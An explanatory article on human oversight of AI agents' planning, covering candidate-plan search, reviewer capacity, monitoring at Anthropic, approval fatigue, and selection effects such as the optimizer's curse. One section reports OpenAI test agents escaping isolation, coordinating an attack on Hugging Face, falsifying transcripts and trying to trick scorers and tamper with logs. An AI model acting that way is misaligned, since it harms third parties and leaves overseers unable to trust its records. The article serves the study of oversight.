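# Human oversight of AI planning when there are more candidate plans than people can review

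## What does overseeing an AI system's planning involve?

Human oversight of AI planning means judging what an AI system plans to do, and stopping or changing the plan where necessary. It mostly concerns AI agents, programs that use a language model to turn a goal in plain words into steps and then carry out those steps with tools such as databases and web browsers. Before it acts, an agent can draw up many more plans than anyone has time to read, and it drops nearly all of them. The people responsible for the result often see only the plan that remains.

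Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its customer records to a new database over a weekend. The move must be finished by Monday morning, and the web shop should stay open as long as possible. The agent drafts several plans. One closes the shop on Saturday night, copies everything at once and switches to the new database. Another copies the records in batches while the shop stays open, then copies whatever changed in the meantime. A third writes every new order to both databases for a week before retiring the old one. A script tests each plan on a small copy of the data, adding points for records that arrive intact and subtracting points for minutes of closure and for finishing late. The batch plan scores highest, so the agent carries it out.

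Each of these drafts is a candidate plan, a course of action that a system generates and may or may not choose. Search means generating candidate plans, scoring them and keeping the better ones. In the more formal version in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026), a search algorithm looks for a route through a graph whose nodes are intermediate states and whose edges are actions. In the migration, a state might be "half the records copied, shop open" and an action might be "copy the next batch".

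The script is the evaluator, the part of the search that scores candidates. A trained model, a test suite or a fixed rule could do the same job. The overseer is the person or group responsible for judging the plans and able to stop or change them, here perhaps the head of IT. The agent also produces a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. The head of IT might read it to find out why the agent preferred batches.

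The script in this example gives no points for being able to go back to the old database if the new one fails. The slow third plan is probably the best in that respect, and an overseer might well care more about being able to go back than about a few hours of closure.

### How systems produce many candidates

The simplest method is best-of-n, which means running the same system n times on the same task and keeping the attempt with the highest score. A language model's output varies from run to run, so more runs give more chances of a good one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, measure the benefit as the expected highest score among n independent attempts. In their example, five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. On average, a single run picked at random scores 5.4 and the better of two scores 7.1, while the best of all five scores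 9. The whole gain comes from choosing among the runs, so the choice has to be good. Wang and colleagues worked on tasks where a program could score every attempt. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that had to pick among their own attempts without such an outside check, and found that they were worse at picking correct solutions than at producing them. A person can also choose. OpenAI's coding agent Codex offers several responses to one task for this purpose, according to an announcement quoted in the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*.

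Tree search builds plans one step at a time and can return to an earlier fork when a branch goes badly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for language models. In each round, the system follows the tree of steps tried so far to a promising fork, has the model propose several next actions, simulates each one until it ends or reaches a depth limit, and records the result at every step that led to it. On the way down, it follows the branch with the highest score, Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is the branch's average reward, N counts visits to the fork, n counts visits to that branch, and c sets how much the system favours less-visited branches. With c = 1 and 20 visits to the fork, a branch that averages 0.7 over 15 visits scores about 1.15, and one that averages 0.5 over 5 visits scores about 1.27, so the system explores the second branch next despite its lower average.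 When the rounds run out, the agent takes whichever first action has the most visits. *TreeFlex* (2026) gives the model more control by having it summarise each saved state and choose which branch to continue.

When many agents work in parallel, each has its own plans. The agents may compete with each other. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes a "tournament" in which agents attempt the same task by different approaches and a judging agent compares the results in pairs until one is left. Agents may also divide the work. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports that hundreds of agents worked in parallel to rewrite the software project Bun in another programming language, with two reviewers on each file. Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches by running small teams whose members shared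 notes on a forum, then keeping the best team's result. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where they tried a team that large, and beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. If that result holds up elsewhere, developers have a good reason to run many teams in parallel. Doing so makes the overseer's job harder, because the history behind a single candidate then includes the work and messages of ten agents.

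### Possible plans, generated plans and plans that people see

Suppose the migration takes ten steps and the agent has ten options at each. That makes 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible sequences. A person who spent one second on each, day and night, would need about 317 years. In general, b options at each of d steps make bᵈ sequences, so the total grows exponentially with the number of steps. An eleventh step would raise it to 100 billion.

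This count overstates the variety. Many sequences are impossible, because nobody can check records before copying them, and many others have the same result. *WebOperator* (2025), a tree search for agents that use websites, merges equivalent actions such as two clicks on the same element. But even if 99.9% of the sequences are impossible or redundant, ten million remain.

Computers cannot evaluate every plan either. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) describes a tree search over predicted future states that expands only some partial paths at each depth and prunes the rest, based on an estimate of the reward each will bring. If a search for a migration plan kept the ten best partial plans after every step, it would score 10 options at the first step and 100 at each of the nine later ones, for a total of 910 partial plans. Pruning a two-step opening rules out the hundred million complete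 sequences that begin with it, and neither the evaluator nor the overseer ever examines them.

The phrase "the plans it considered" could refer to several different numbers. Ten billion plans are possible. The system generates 910 of them in part and 100 to the last step. It produces text that a person could follow for even fewer, since a search program can store only a score for a candidate. A person sees perhaps three plans, or one.

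The last two numbers differ even when the records are good. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the documentation for running dozens to hundreds of agents from one script in Claude Code, explains that intermediate results stay in the script's variables. The user can open any agent and read its instructions, recent tool calls and result, but the product's built-in research workflow automatically delivers only one report at the end.

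The number of candidates is also likely to stay large because a search with a reliable evaluator keeps improving, though slowly, as it draws more of them. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of N candidates beats the average by roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations, an approximation Wang and colleagues use for large N. By that formula, the best of 100 candidates scores about 3.0 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 scores about 4.3 above it. Anyone who can afford the computing may find the extra gain worthwhile, but a person reading every candidate would have a hundred times as much text to read.

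### Where a person can step in

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise an agent while it runs, because nobody can list its possible action sequences in advance and testing before release therefore cannot be enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends that they make decisions at defined points, scrutinize risky or hard-to-reverse actions more closely, and require fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. For a system that plans by search, the natural points for these decisions are before the search, when plans have been shortlisted, during execution and afterwards.

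Before the search, a person can set the goal and rule things out. In the migration, the head of IT could forbid the agent to delete anything from the old database. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents, and all of them saw a need to constrain the agent. They differed a lot in how far they went. One kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete, and another left every setting at its default. Many also drafted plans together with the agent or cut a job into small pieces, partly to save themselves trouble in review. (Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, so these habits may not be typical.)

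At the shortlist, the person approves, changes or rejects a plan before anything happens. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in some permission modes shows the phases of a large run and lets the user start it, read the full script or cancel, while in others it starts without asking. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. The head of IT may sensibly agree to "copy the records in batches" and have no way of knowing that the copying command will read 3 April as 4 March. The evaluator has also removed most of the alternatives by this point, which affects how much assurance the approval gives.

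While an agent carries out a plan, a person can watch, pause or stop it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they studied rarely did so, and that most never looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked. The researchers suspect that watching seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small, a reason that would not apply to a long migration. A Claude Code workflow takes no new instructions midway, and Anthropic advises users who want to sign off between stages to run each stage separately. If an agent asks for approval only after doing something irreversible, the person is being notified and has no control over the outcome, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*.

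After the system has acted, a person can check the result and repair it. The developers talked about this kind of oversight most. For the migration, it might mean comparing a sample of customer records in both databases on Monday, which is possible only if somebody protected the old database on Friday.

### What effective oversight requires

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, gives four conditions for effective oversight. Knowledge is a realistic grasp of what the system can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means seeing enough of its work, including intermediate steps and assumptions as well as the final output. Control is the power to direct the system, for instance by limiting its access to data or requiring confirmation for certain actions. Intervention means stepping in to fix a problem in time.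 It depends on the other three, and the ability to step in is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to do so. Passi and Singh complain that companies tend to supply intervention first, because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows that checking only an agent's output can miss a faulty method. An agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The lead researcher could describe the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong" only because his team had looked at the steps and knew what the right ones were.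 Because the fieldwork covers one laboratory, the four conditions are better read as a list of things that can be missing than as a measured finding.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates oversight from control. It defines control as operational activity, before or while a system runs, that aims to prevent failures. Oversight either consists of policy and governance or happens afterwards, and often aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. By these definitions, a rule that blocks deletions is control, and Monday's comparison of records is oversight. Passi and Singh instead count control as part of oversight. Their wider definition suits planning better, because an overseer who could judge the agent's plan but not change it would be of little use to the company. Manheim and Homewood's distinction is still a useful reminder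 that oversight can prevent harm only if it includes some means of control.

Manheim and Homewood also suggest coverage × detection × remediation as a rough measure when nothing better exists. In planning, coverage is the share of candidate plans that a person has reviewed. If staff review one plan in ten, notice half the faults in those plans, and can repair four out of five of the faults they notice, then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, so they repair one fault in 25, assuming that faults are as common in the plans they skip. More reviewers would raise coverage, but detection is harder to raise. A further review can catch what a tired reviewer missed, but Manheim and Homewood observe that it cannot help when reviewers lack the understanding to recognise that kind of failure.

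Full observability means the overseer can see every recorded step of a system's reasoning. Practical understanding means knowing enough about a plan, and why the system chose it, to predict its effects, spot its faults and decide whether to allow it.

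## How many plans can people review, and how well?

An overseer who can see everything the agents did still needs time to read the record. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a team of five AI agents in which one plans and directs while the others write code, run code, handle files and browse the web. Researchers asked the team which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute, a typical speed for ordinary prose, would need about 30 minutes to read that log.

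### Reading time and coverage

Those 30 minutes cover one attempt at one trivia question. If the system had used best-of-n with 100 attempts, the logs would take about 50 hours to read. Ten thousand such logs would take about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years for someone who reads 35 hours a week. In one week, this person would read 70 logs, or 0.7% of them. This estimate is optimistic because an agent's log is denser than ordinary prose and a reviewer also has to compare attempts.

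With a fixed number of reviewers, the share of plans they can review falls as the number of candidates grows. If scores follow a bell curve, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the expected score of the best plan by only about 1.3 standard deviations, but reviewing the same share of plans would take 100 times as many reviewers.

Reviewers can also read faster, but then they notice fewer of the faults in what they read. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours. If she spends 30 minutes on each log, she reads 16 and notices half the faults. If she spends three minutes on each, she skims 160, but she finds more faults in total only if she still notices more than one in twenty. Whether she does depends on the kind of fault. She can easily spot in three minutes that a plan closes the web shop for two days, but not that a command misreads dates.

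Many language-model planners write only a few candidate plans for each task, so a person can read them all. With these systems, reviewers' workload depends mainly on how many agents are running and how long each agent's record is.

### The scale of current deployments

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on the agents that do research and engineering inside the company. In August, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. Of the more than a billion agent decisions Anthropic analysed that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second monitor checks the transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person.

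Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the second monitor flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. If both newspapers are describing the same flags, the agents produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and people receive one in every one or two million through this process. The engineers who start the agents also look at some of the agents' work, so people review a larger share in total, but neither newspaper gives a figure.

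The 50 transcripts are also the ones the monitors rank as most worrying, so they probably contain many more faults than 50 picked at random. But a person will almost never see a fault that the monitors miss. Anthropic's use of this arrangement is still understandable, given how long reading takes. If each transcript took as long to read as the Magentic-One log, the 50 would take 25 hours a week, and the 100,000 flagged ones would keep about 1,400 people reading full time.

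In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident produced a large set of records that outside investigators then tried to read. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs what the agents did. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them came to share a message board. The first message appeared on the evening of 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack. By the end of 13 July, when activity had dropped sharply, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

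People took longer to work out what had happened. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, nearly 12 days after the first message, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The investigators had unusually good records. OpenAI gave them the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and unedited reasoning of a single agent. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Reading the board alone at 30 seconds per message would have taken them about 580 hours, or nearly five weeks each, and the transcripts were extremely long. So they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Their automatic classifier was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's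 scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories.

Some of the investigators' difficulties had little to do with volume. Although they were three specialists with nearly complete records, they at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An overseer who has to decide during a run has less time and usually less expertise than these investigators had.

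### How many agents can one person supervise?

Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, writes that his colleague Sverker Janson can have seven agents running in separate windows at once. Research on people who supervise robots offers a way to estimate whether that is too many. The estimate, called fan-out, is

systems per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a system can work acceptably unattended, and interaction time is how long a person needs to check it and set it going again. If an agent works alone for 30 minutes and each check takes five, one person can supervise 30/5 + 1 = 7 agents. While the first agent works, the person can spend five minutes with each of the other six and return in time. If each check meant spending 30 minutes reading a record as long as the Magentic-One log, one person could supervise only 30/30 + 1 =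 2. At seven agents per person, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would need about 4,300 supervisors at any one time.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent and that switching between them takes no time. If the supervisor needs two minutes to remember what each agent was doing, interaction time rises to seven minutes and fan-out falls to about 5.3. If two agents edit the same customer database, a correction to one can create work for the other. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to be independent, but hundreds of them were working together. A supervisor who checked seven of them in turn might have noticed seven odd transcripts without realising that the agents were connected.

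As agents become able to work alone for longer, a person can supervise more of them only if review time grows more slowly than working time. Longer runs leave more to check. An agent that works for five hours and needs 50 minutes of review has the same fan-out as one that works for 30 minutes and needs five. Reviewers can save time by skimming, but they then miss more.

Adomaitis thinks that seeing everything is the wrong goal. An experienced project manager cannot know every detail of a project but can often sense when something is off, and he argues that people could supervise agents the same way if better interfaces showed them where to look. This is a fair objection to treating coverage as an end in itself. But managers develop that sense by learning how a particular kind of work goes wrong, and they still need some visible sign of trouble. The agent that used one fruit fly to represent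 the whole group produced a tidy file with a plausible answer, so a supervisor would have had little to notice.

### Attention under load

Psychologists have found several reasons to doubt an assumption in the arithmetic so far, that the hundredth review of the day is as good as the first.

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures crowded with other objects. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed about 7% of the tools. When only one picture in 100 contained one, they missed about 30%, because they had got used to answering "no" and stopped looking sooner. Reading a plan takes longer than scanning a picture and draws on different skills, so these percentages may not carry over. Still, a reviewer who has approved 99 sound plans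 in a row has a similar reason to expect the next one to be sound.

If the percentages did carry over, a more reliable agent would still be safer overall. If half of an agent's plans were faulty and the reviewer missed 7% of those, 3.5% of all plans would be faulty and approved, compared with 0.3% if only 1% were faulty and the reviewer missed 30%. But the reviewer would contribute less to that safety, which matters most when the rare fault is also a serious one, such as a migration plan that deletes the old database before anyone has tested the new one.

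People also lean towards an automated system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. The bias is worse when people see the suggestion before forming their own view, as overseers do when an agent presents a finished plan and asks for approval.

Approval fatigue builds up when requests keep coming. Suppose the migration agent asks the head of IT for permission 40 times on a Saturday, and the first 39 requests are harmless. By the fortieth, she may click "approve" without reading. Her approval rate alone cannot show whether this has happened, because a careful reviewer would also have approved the first 39. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest more telling signs in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. One is that the time spent on each review falls while the approval rate stays the same. Another is that complicated requests get no more time than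 simple ones.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's main argument is that, over months and years, "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply to AI agents an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983: the more of a job a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, although the operator has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed show what this might look like. By Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's account, these experienced developers had grown distant from the code they had to review and found it hard to fix even simple problems in it. They took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

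Experiments support part of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments in which Shen and Tamkin studied developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the library and their ability to read code and debug, and did not save them much time on average. But they were beginners with the library and were using AI to do a task, so the experiments are weak evidence about an expert who spends her days reviewing an agent's work. A person could conceivably learn a good deal from reading plans closely. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that people lose, or never gain, skills they hand over to AI than for the claim that reviewing is itself harmful.

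Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe how poor review could make agents harder to review. Developers often treat users' approvals as a sign that an agent did well and use them to improve it. If tired reviewers approve any plan that is short and sounds confident, training on their approvals would favour plans that are easy to skim. The researchers say this could happen without anyone intending it, but do not claim to have measured it in a deployed agent.

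Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine user judges a page that is already there, while an agent's supervisor has to follow a plan that changes as it runs. They favour regular breaks, rotation between tasks, periods of work without AI, and asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's. All of these take time that the agents were supposed to save, and some early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. Making people feel answerable for the outcome may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

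### What happened to review when output doubled

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one way such systems can fail. Oversight is saturated when reviewers are fully occupied, so that extra output gets no extra scrutiny. If agents produce 100 changes a day and people can review 80, after 30 days 600 changes are waiting, more than a week's work. The organisation has to slow the agents down, let some changes through unread or spend less time on each.

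The best record of what a company does in this position comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. It is more like a chosen plan than a candidate, but companies record who reviewed it and what they wrote.

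The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to handle. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
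| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Judging by comments, reviewers seem to have had a fixed monthly limit on careful reading. The total number of pull requests tripled and the share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

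Despite this, the usual warning signs did not appear. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that end up in the shared code, fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging a change labelled as AI-written, developers did not open bug fixes more often than new features.

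The merge rate is weak evidence about review quality because it depends on reviewers' own decisions. If reviewers become more lenient, they merge more bad changes, and the rate may even improve. Reverts are better evidence because they come after the merge, but people can only revert the faults they notice. If 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty and people notice and revert 40% of those, there are 20 reverts, or 2% of all changes. If 200 of 2,000 later changes are faulty and people notice and revert 20% of those, there are 40 reverts, which is still 2%, although faults have become twice as common.

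He and colleagues also note that rapid growth in new changes dilutes the revert rate, that the company may have applied its AI label more often to safe changes, and that neither rate captures outages or code that will be hard to maintain. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for new features, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They claim only that quality did not suddenly drop.

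The data cannot rule out a more favourable explanation, in which the missing comments would have caught few serious faults or the automated reviewers caught those faults instead. If so, the company lost little by reading less. Its developers would still have learned less about how their colleagues' code works, since reviewing is one way they learn this, and reverts do not measure that loss. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools.

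Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. Bodkin and colleagues analysed pull requests from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for changes without them. The fall to 46% suggests that the extra load also reduced attention to changes with no detected AI use, though wordier code or undetected AI use could explain some of the fall.

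People reviewed the smallest share of changes from accounts that submitted them in bulk, with at least 300 merged in some quarter. They reviewed fewer than 30% of these changes, or about 40% counting only projects that were active throughout, compared with about 50% in early 2024. For ordinary changes with no sign of AI, the rate stayed near 80%.

Some studies find that reviewers examine agents' code more closely than people's. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than those from people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled changes drew about 9% more comments than comparable changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found less scrutiny in open-source projects, where most pull requests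 written jointly by people and AI closed without any explicit review. These findings could both be true if reviewers write more about each change they open but open a smaller share of them.

AI companies may be under more pressure than any of these projects. METR (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

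### Measuring how well people review

None of these studies measured detection directly, because nobody knew how many faults there were to find. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend planting known errors among an agent's real outputs. If a company plants 20 faulty migration plans among 400 real ones and its reviewers catch 12, their detection rate for that kind of fault is 60%. The estimate will probably be too high if the planted faults are cruder than real ones, or if reviewers look harder because they have learned that faults are common. Looking harder could be useful in itself, since it would counteract the tendency to miss rare targets. However, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that employers could use such monitoring to judge staff.

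Bodkin and colleagues instead propose testing people's understanding through comprehension audits. Independent auditors pick a piece of AI research work and ask the people responsible for it to explain, without help from an AI system, how it works, why they designed it that way and how it fails. If the group fails the audit, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until someone understands it. Auditors judge what people understood when they approved the work, so cramming before the audit should not count. No AI company has tried such an audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time.

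## What happens when people see only the plan that scored best?

An overseer with time to read only one plan will usually read the one with the highest score. A search that selects plans for their high scores also tends to select plans whose scores are too high. The overseer cannot tell how far off the top plan's score is by reading that plan alone.

### Why the winning score is too high

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if their estimates are right on average. This is the selection effect. In their simplest example, quoted on the forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who chooses that option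 overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the paper first reported. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected some figures that a simulation error had made too low. If the three true values lie one unit apart, the corrected average disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22, even though the person picks the best option 73% of the time.

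In the migration, suppose each plan's score is its true value to the company plus an error made by the test script. Assume that true values and errors are independent and that both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A plan can score high because it is good or because the error raised its score, and usually both contribute to the winner's score. Since true values and errors vary equally, each accounts for half of a high score on average, so a plan that scores 4 is worth about 2.

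The scores themselves have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner of 10 candidates scores about 1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.2 and has a true value of about 1.1. The same calculation works for larger searches. (The approximation √(2 ln N) would give slightly higher figures.)

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value if the evaluator made no errors |
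|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

More search still helps here, since the company gets a plan worth 2.7 instead of 1.1. But the winning plan's score also overstates its value by 2.7 instead of 1.1, so an overseer who takes scores at face value makes a larger error as the search grows.

Smith and Winkler propose pulling every score towards the average, and pulling unreliable scores further. In this example, the overseer would multiply each score by the variance of true values divided by the variance of scores, which is 1/(1 + 1) = ½. If all the scores are equally reliable, the same plan still ranks first, but she expects less of it. If some are less reliable than others, the correction can change which plan she chooses. Suppose a plan using a familiar method scores 4 and one using a new method scores 5, but errors for new methods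 have a variance of 4 instead of 1. The familiar plan is worth about 4 × ½ = 2 and the new one about 5 × 1/(1 + 4) = 1. To make this correction, somebody has to find out the true value of at least some plans and measure how far off the script's scores usually are.

Companies that run many online experiments have the same problem. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, trace it to using one experiment both to choose a change and to measure its effect. The bias is larger when measurements are noisy or the threshold for selection is high, and smaller when the true effect is large. This suggests an easy check for the migration, which is to test the winner again on a different copy of the data. The winner of 10,000 candidates would average 5.4 in the first test and 2.7 in the second, because the lucky errors would not repeat. A second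 test would not correct errors that come from a gap in the script. For example, if the script gives no points for being able to go back to the old database, the second score will leave that out too.

### When a few errors are enormous

Errors that follow a bell curve are almost never more than a few standard deviations from zero, but some ways of scoring produce rare errors that are far larger. Suppose the script divides the number of records copied by the minutes the shop was closed. If a faulty timer records ten minutes as a hundredth of a minute, that plan's score is 1,000 times too high, and it will rank above every plan that was timed correctly.

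Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the result of selecting by score depends on how common extreme errors are. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In one of their models, a system accepts only options that score above a threshold, and the threshold keeps rising. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, and true values are not, the expected true value of an accepted option falls back to the average for all options, so the search achieves nothing. If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising with the threshold.

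If true values still follow the bell curve but errors exceed any amount x (from 1 upwards) with probability 1/x², one error in 100 is larger than 10, and one in 10,000 is larger than 100. The winner's average true value is then about 0.3 with 100 candidates and 0.03 with 10,000, compared with 1.8 and 2.7 before. The largest of 10,000 errors is typically around 100, while the best of 10,000 true values is only about 3.9, so which plan ranks first depends almost entirely on the errors.

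Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are models trained to score text and often serve as evaluators. They scored tens of thousands of passages of random and model-written text, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. A separate search for text with extreme scores found only modest gains. These results are mildly reassuring about those two models, but a hand-written script for scoring plans can easily have worse errors. Their favourable result also requires errors to be unrelated to true value, which they say seems not to hold in practice. It doesn't hold in the migration either, because skipping the backup makes a plan dangerous and also makes it finish sooner, which leads the script to overrate it.

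### A rare harmful plan that looks good

Suppose one candidate plan in 10,000 is harmful but convincing. For example, it might finish early because it deletes the old database as it goes. The chance that a pool of n candidates contains at least one such plan is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That is 0.1% for 10 candidates, 1% for 100, 63% for 10,000 and nearly 100% for 100,000.

The harmful plan does damage only if it appears in the pool and scores highest. In the bell-curve example, the best harmless plan scores about 3.5 in a pool of 100 and 5.4 in a pool of 10,000. If the harmful plan scores 7, because the script counts the time saved and ignores the deletion, it wins almost every time it appears. The system would choose it in 63% of searches with 10,000 candidates and 96% of searches with 100,000. If it scores only 4, about 23 harmless plans in a pool of 10,000 score higher, so the system almost never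 chooses it. At that score, the chance that the system chooses it peaks at about 1.5%, in searches of roughly 400 candidates.

So a larger search can crowd out a mildly overrated plan while making it nearly certain that a badly overrated one wins. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a general condition for tasks whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose right answers get higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. With few candidates, the averages matter most and best-of-n improves on a single attempt. With many, the spread matters most, and the chance of choosing a right answer eventually falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

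n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w are those of wrong answers. If correct answers score one point more on average and have a standard deviation of 1, the crossover comes at about 270,000 candidates when wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.2. It comes at about 260 when that figure is 1.3, and at about 7 when it is 1.5. A developer who misjudges the spread slightly could therefore be wrong about a safe number of candidates by a factor of 1,000.

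A reviewer may also struggle to find fault with the selected plan, because the features that raise its score, such as a tidy structure or a short estimated closure, can impress people too. Careful checking might still find the flaw if it isn't too hard to spot.

### Experiments on searching too hard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained "proxy" reward models on its ratings. When they selected answers by proxy score, the gold score rose at first and then fell as the selection became stronger, a decline they called overoptimization.

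They measured the strength of selection by KL divergence, which expresses how far the selected answers differ, as a distribution, from the model's ordinary answers. For best-of-n, researchers usually calculate it as

log n − (n − 1)/n,

using the natural logarithm. This gives 1.4 for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 8.2 for 10,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound and not always the exact value. If a model gives the same answer every time, for instance, choosing among 100 copies changes nothing, so the real divergence is zero.

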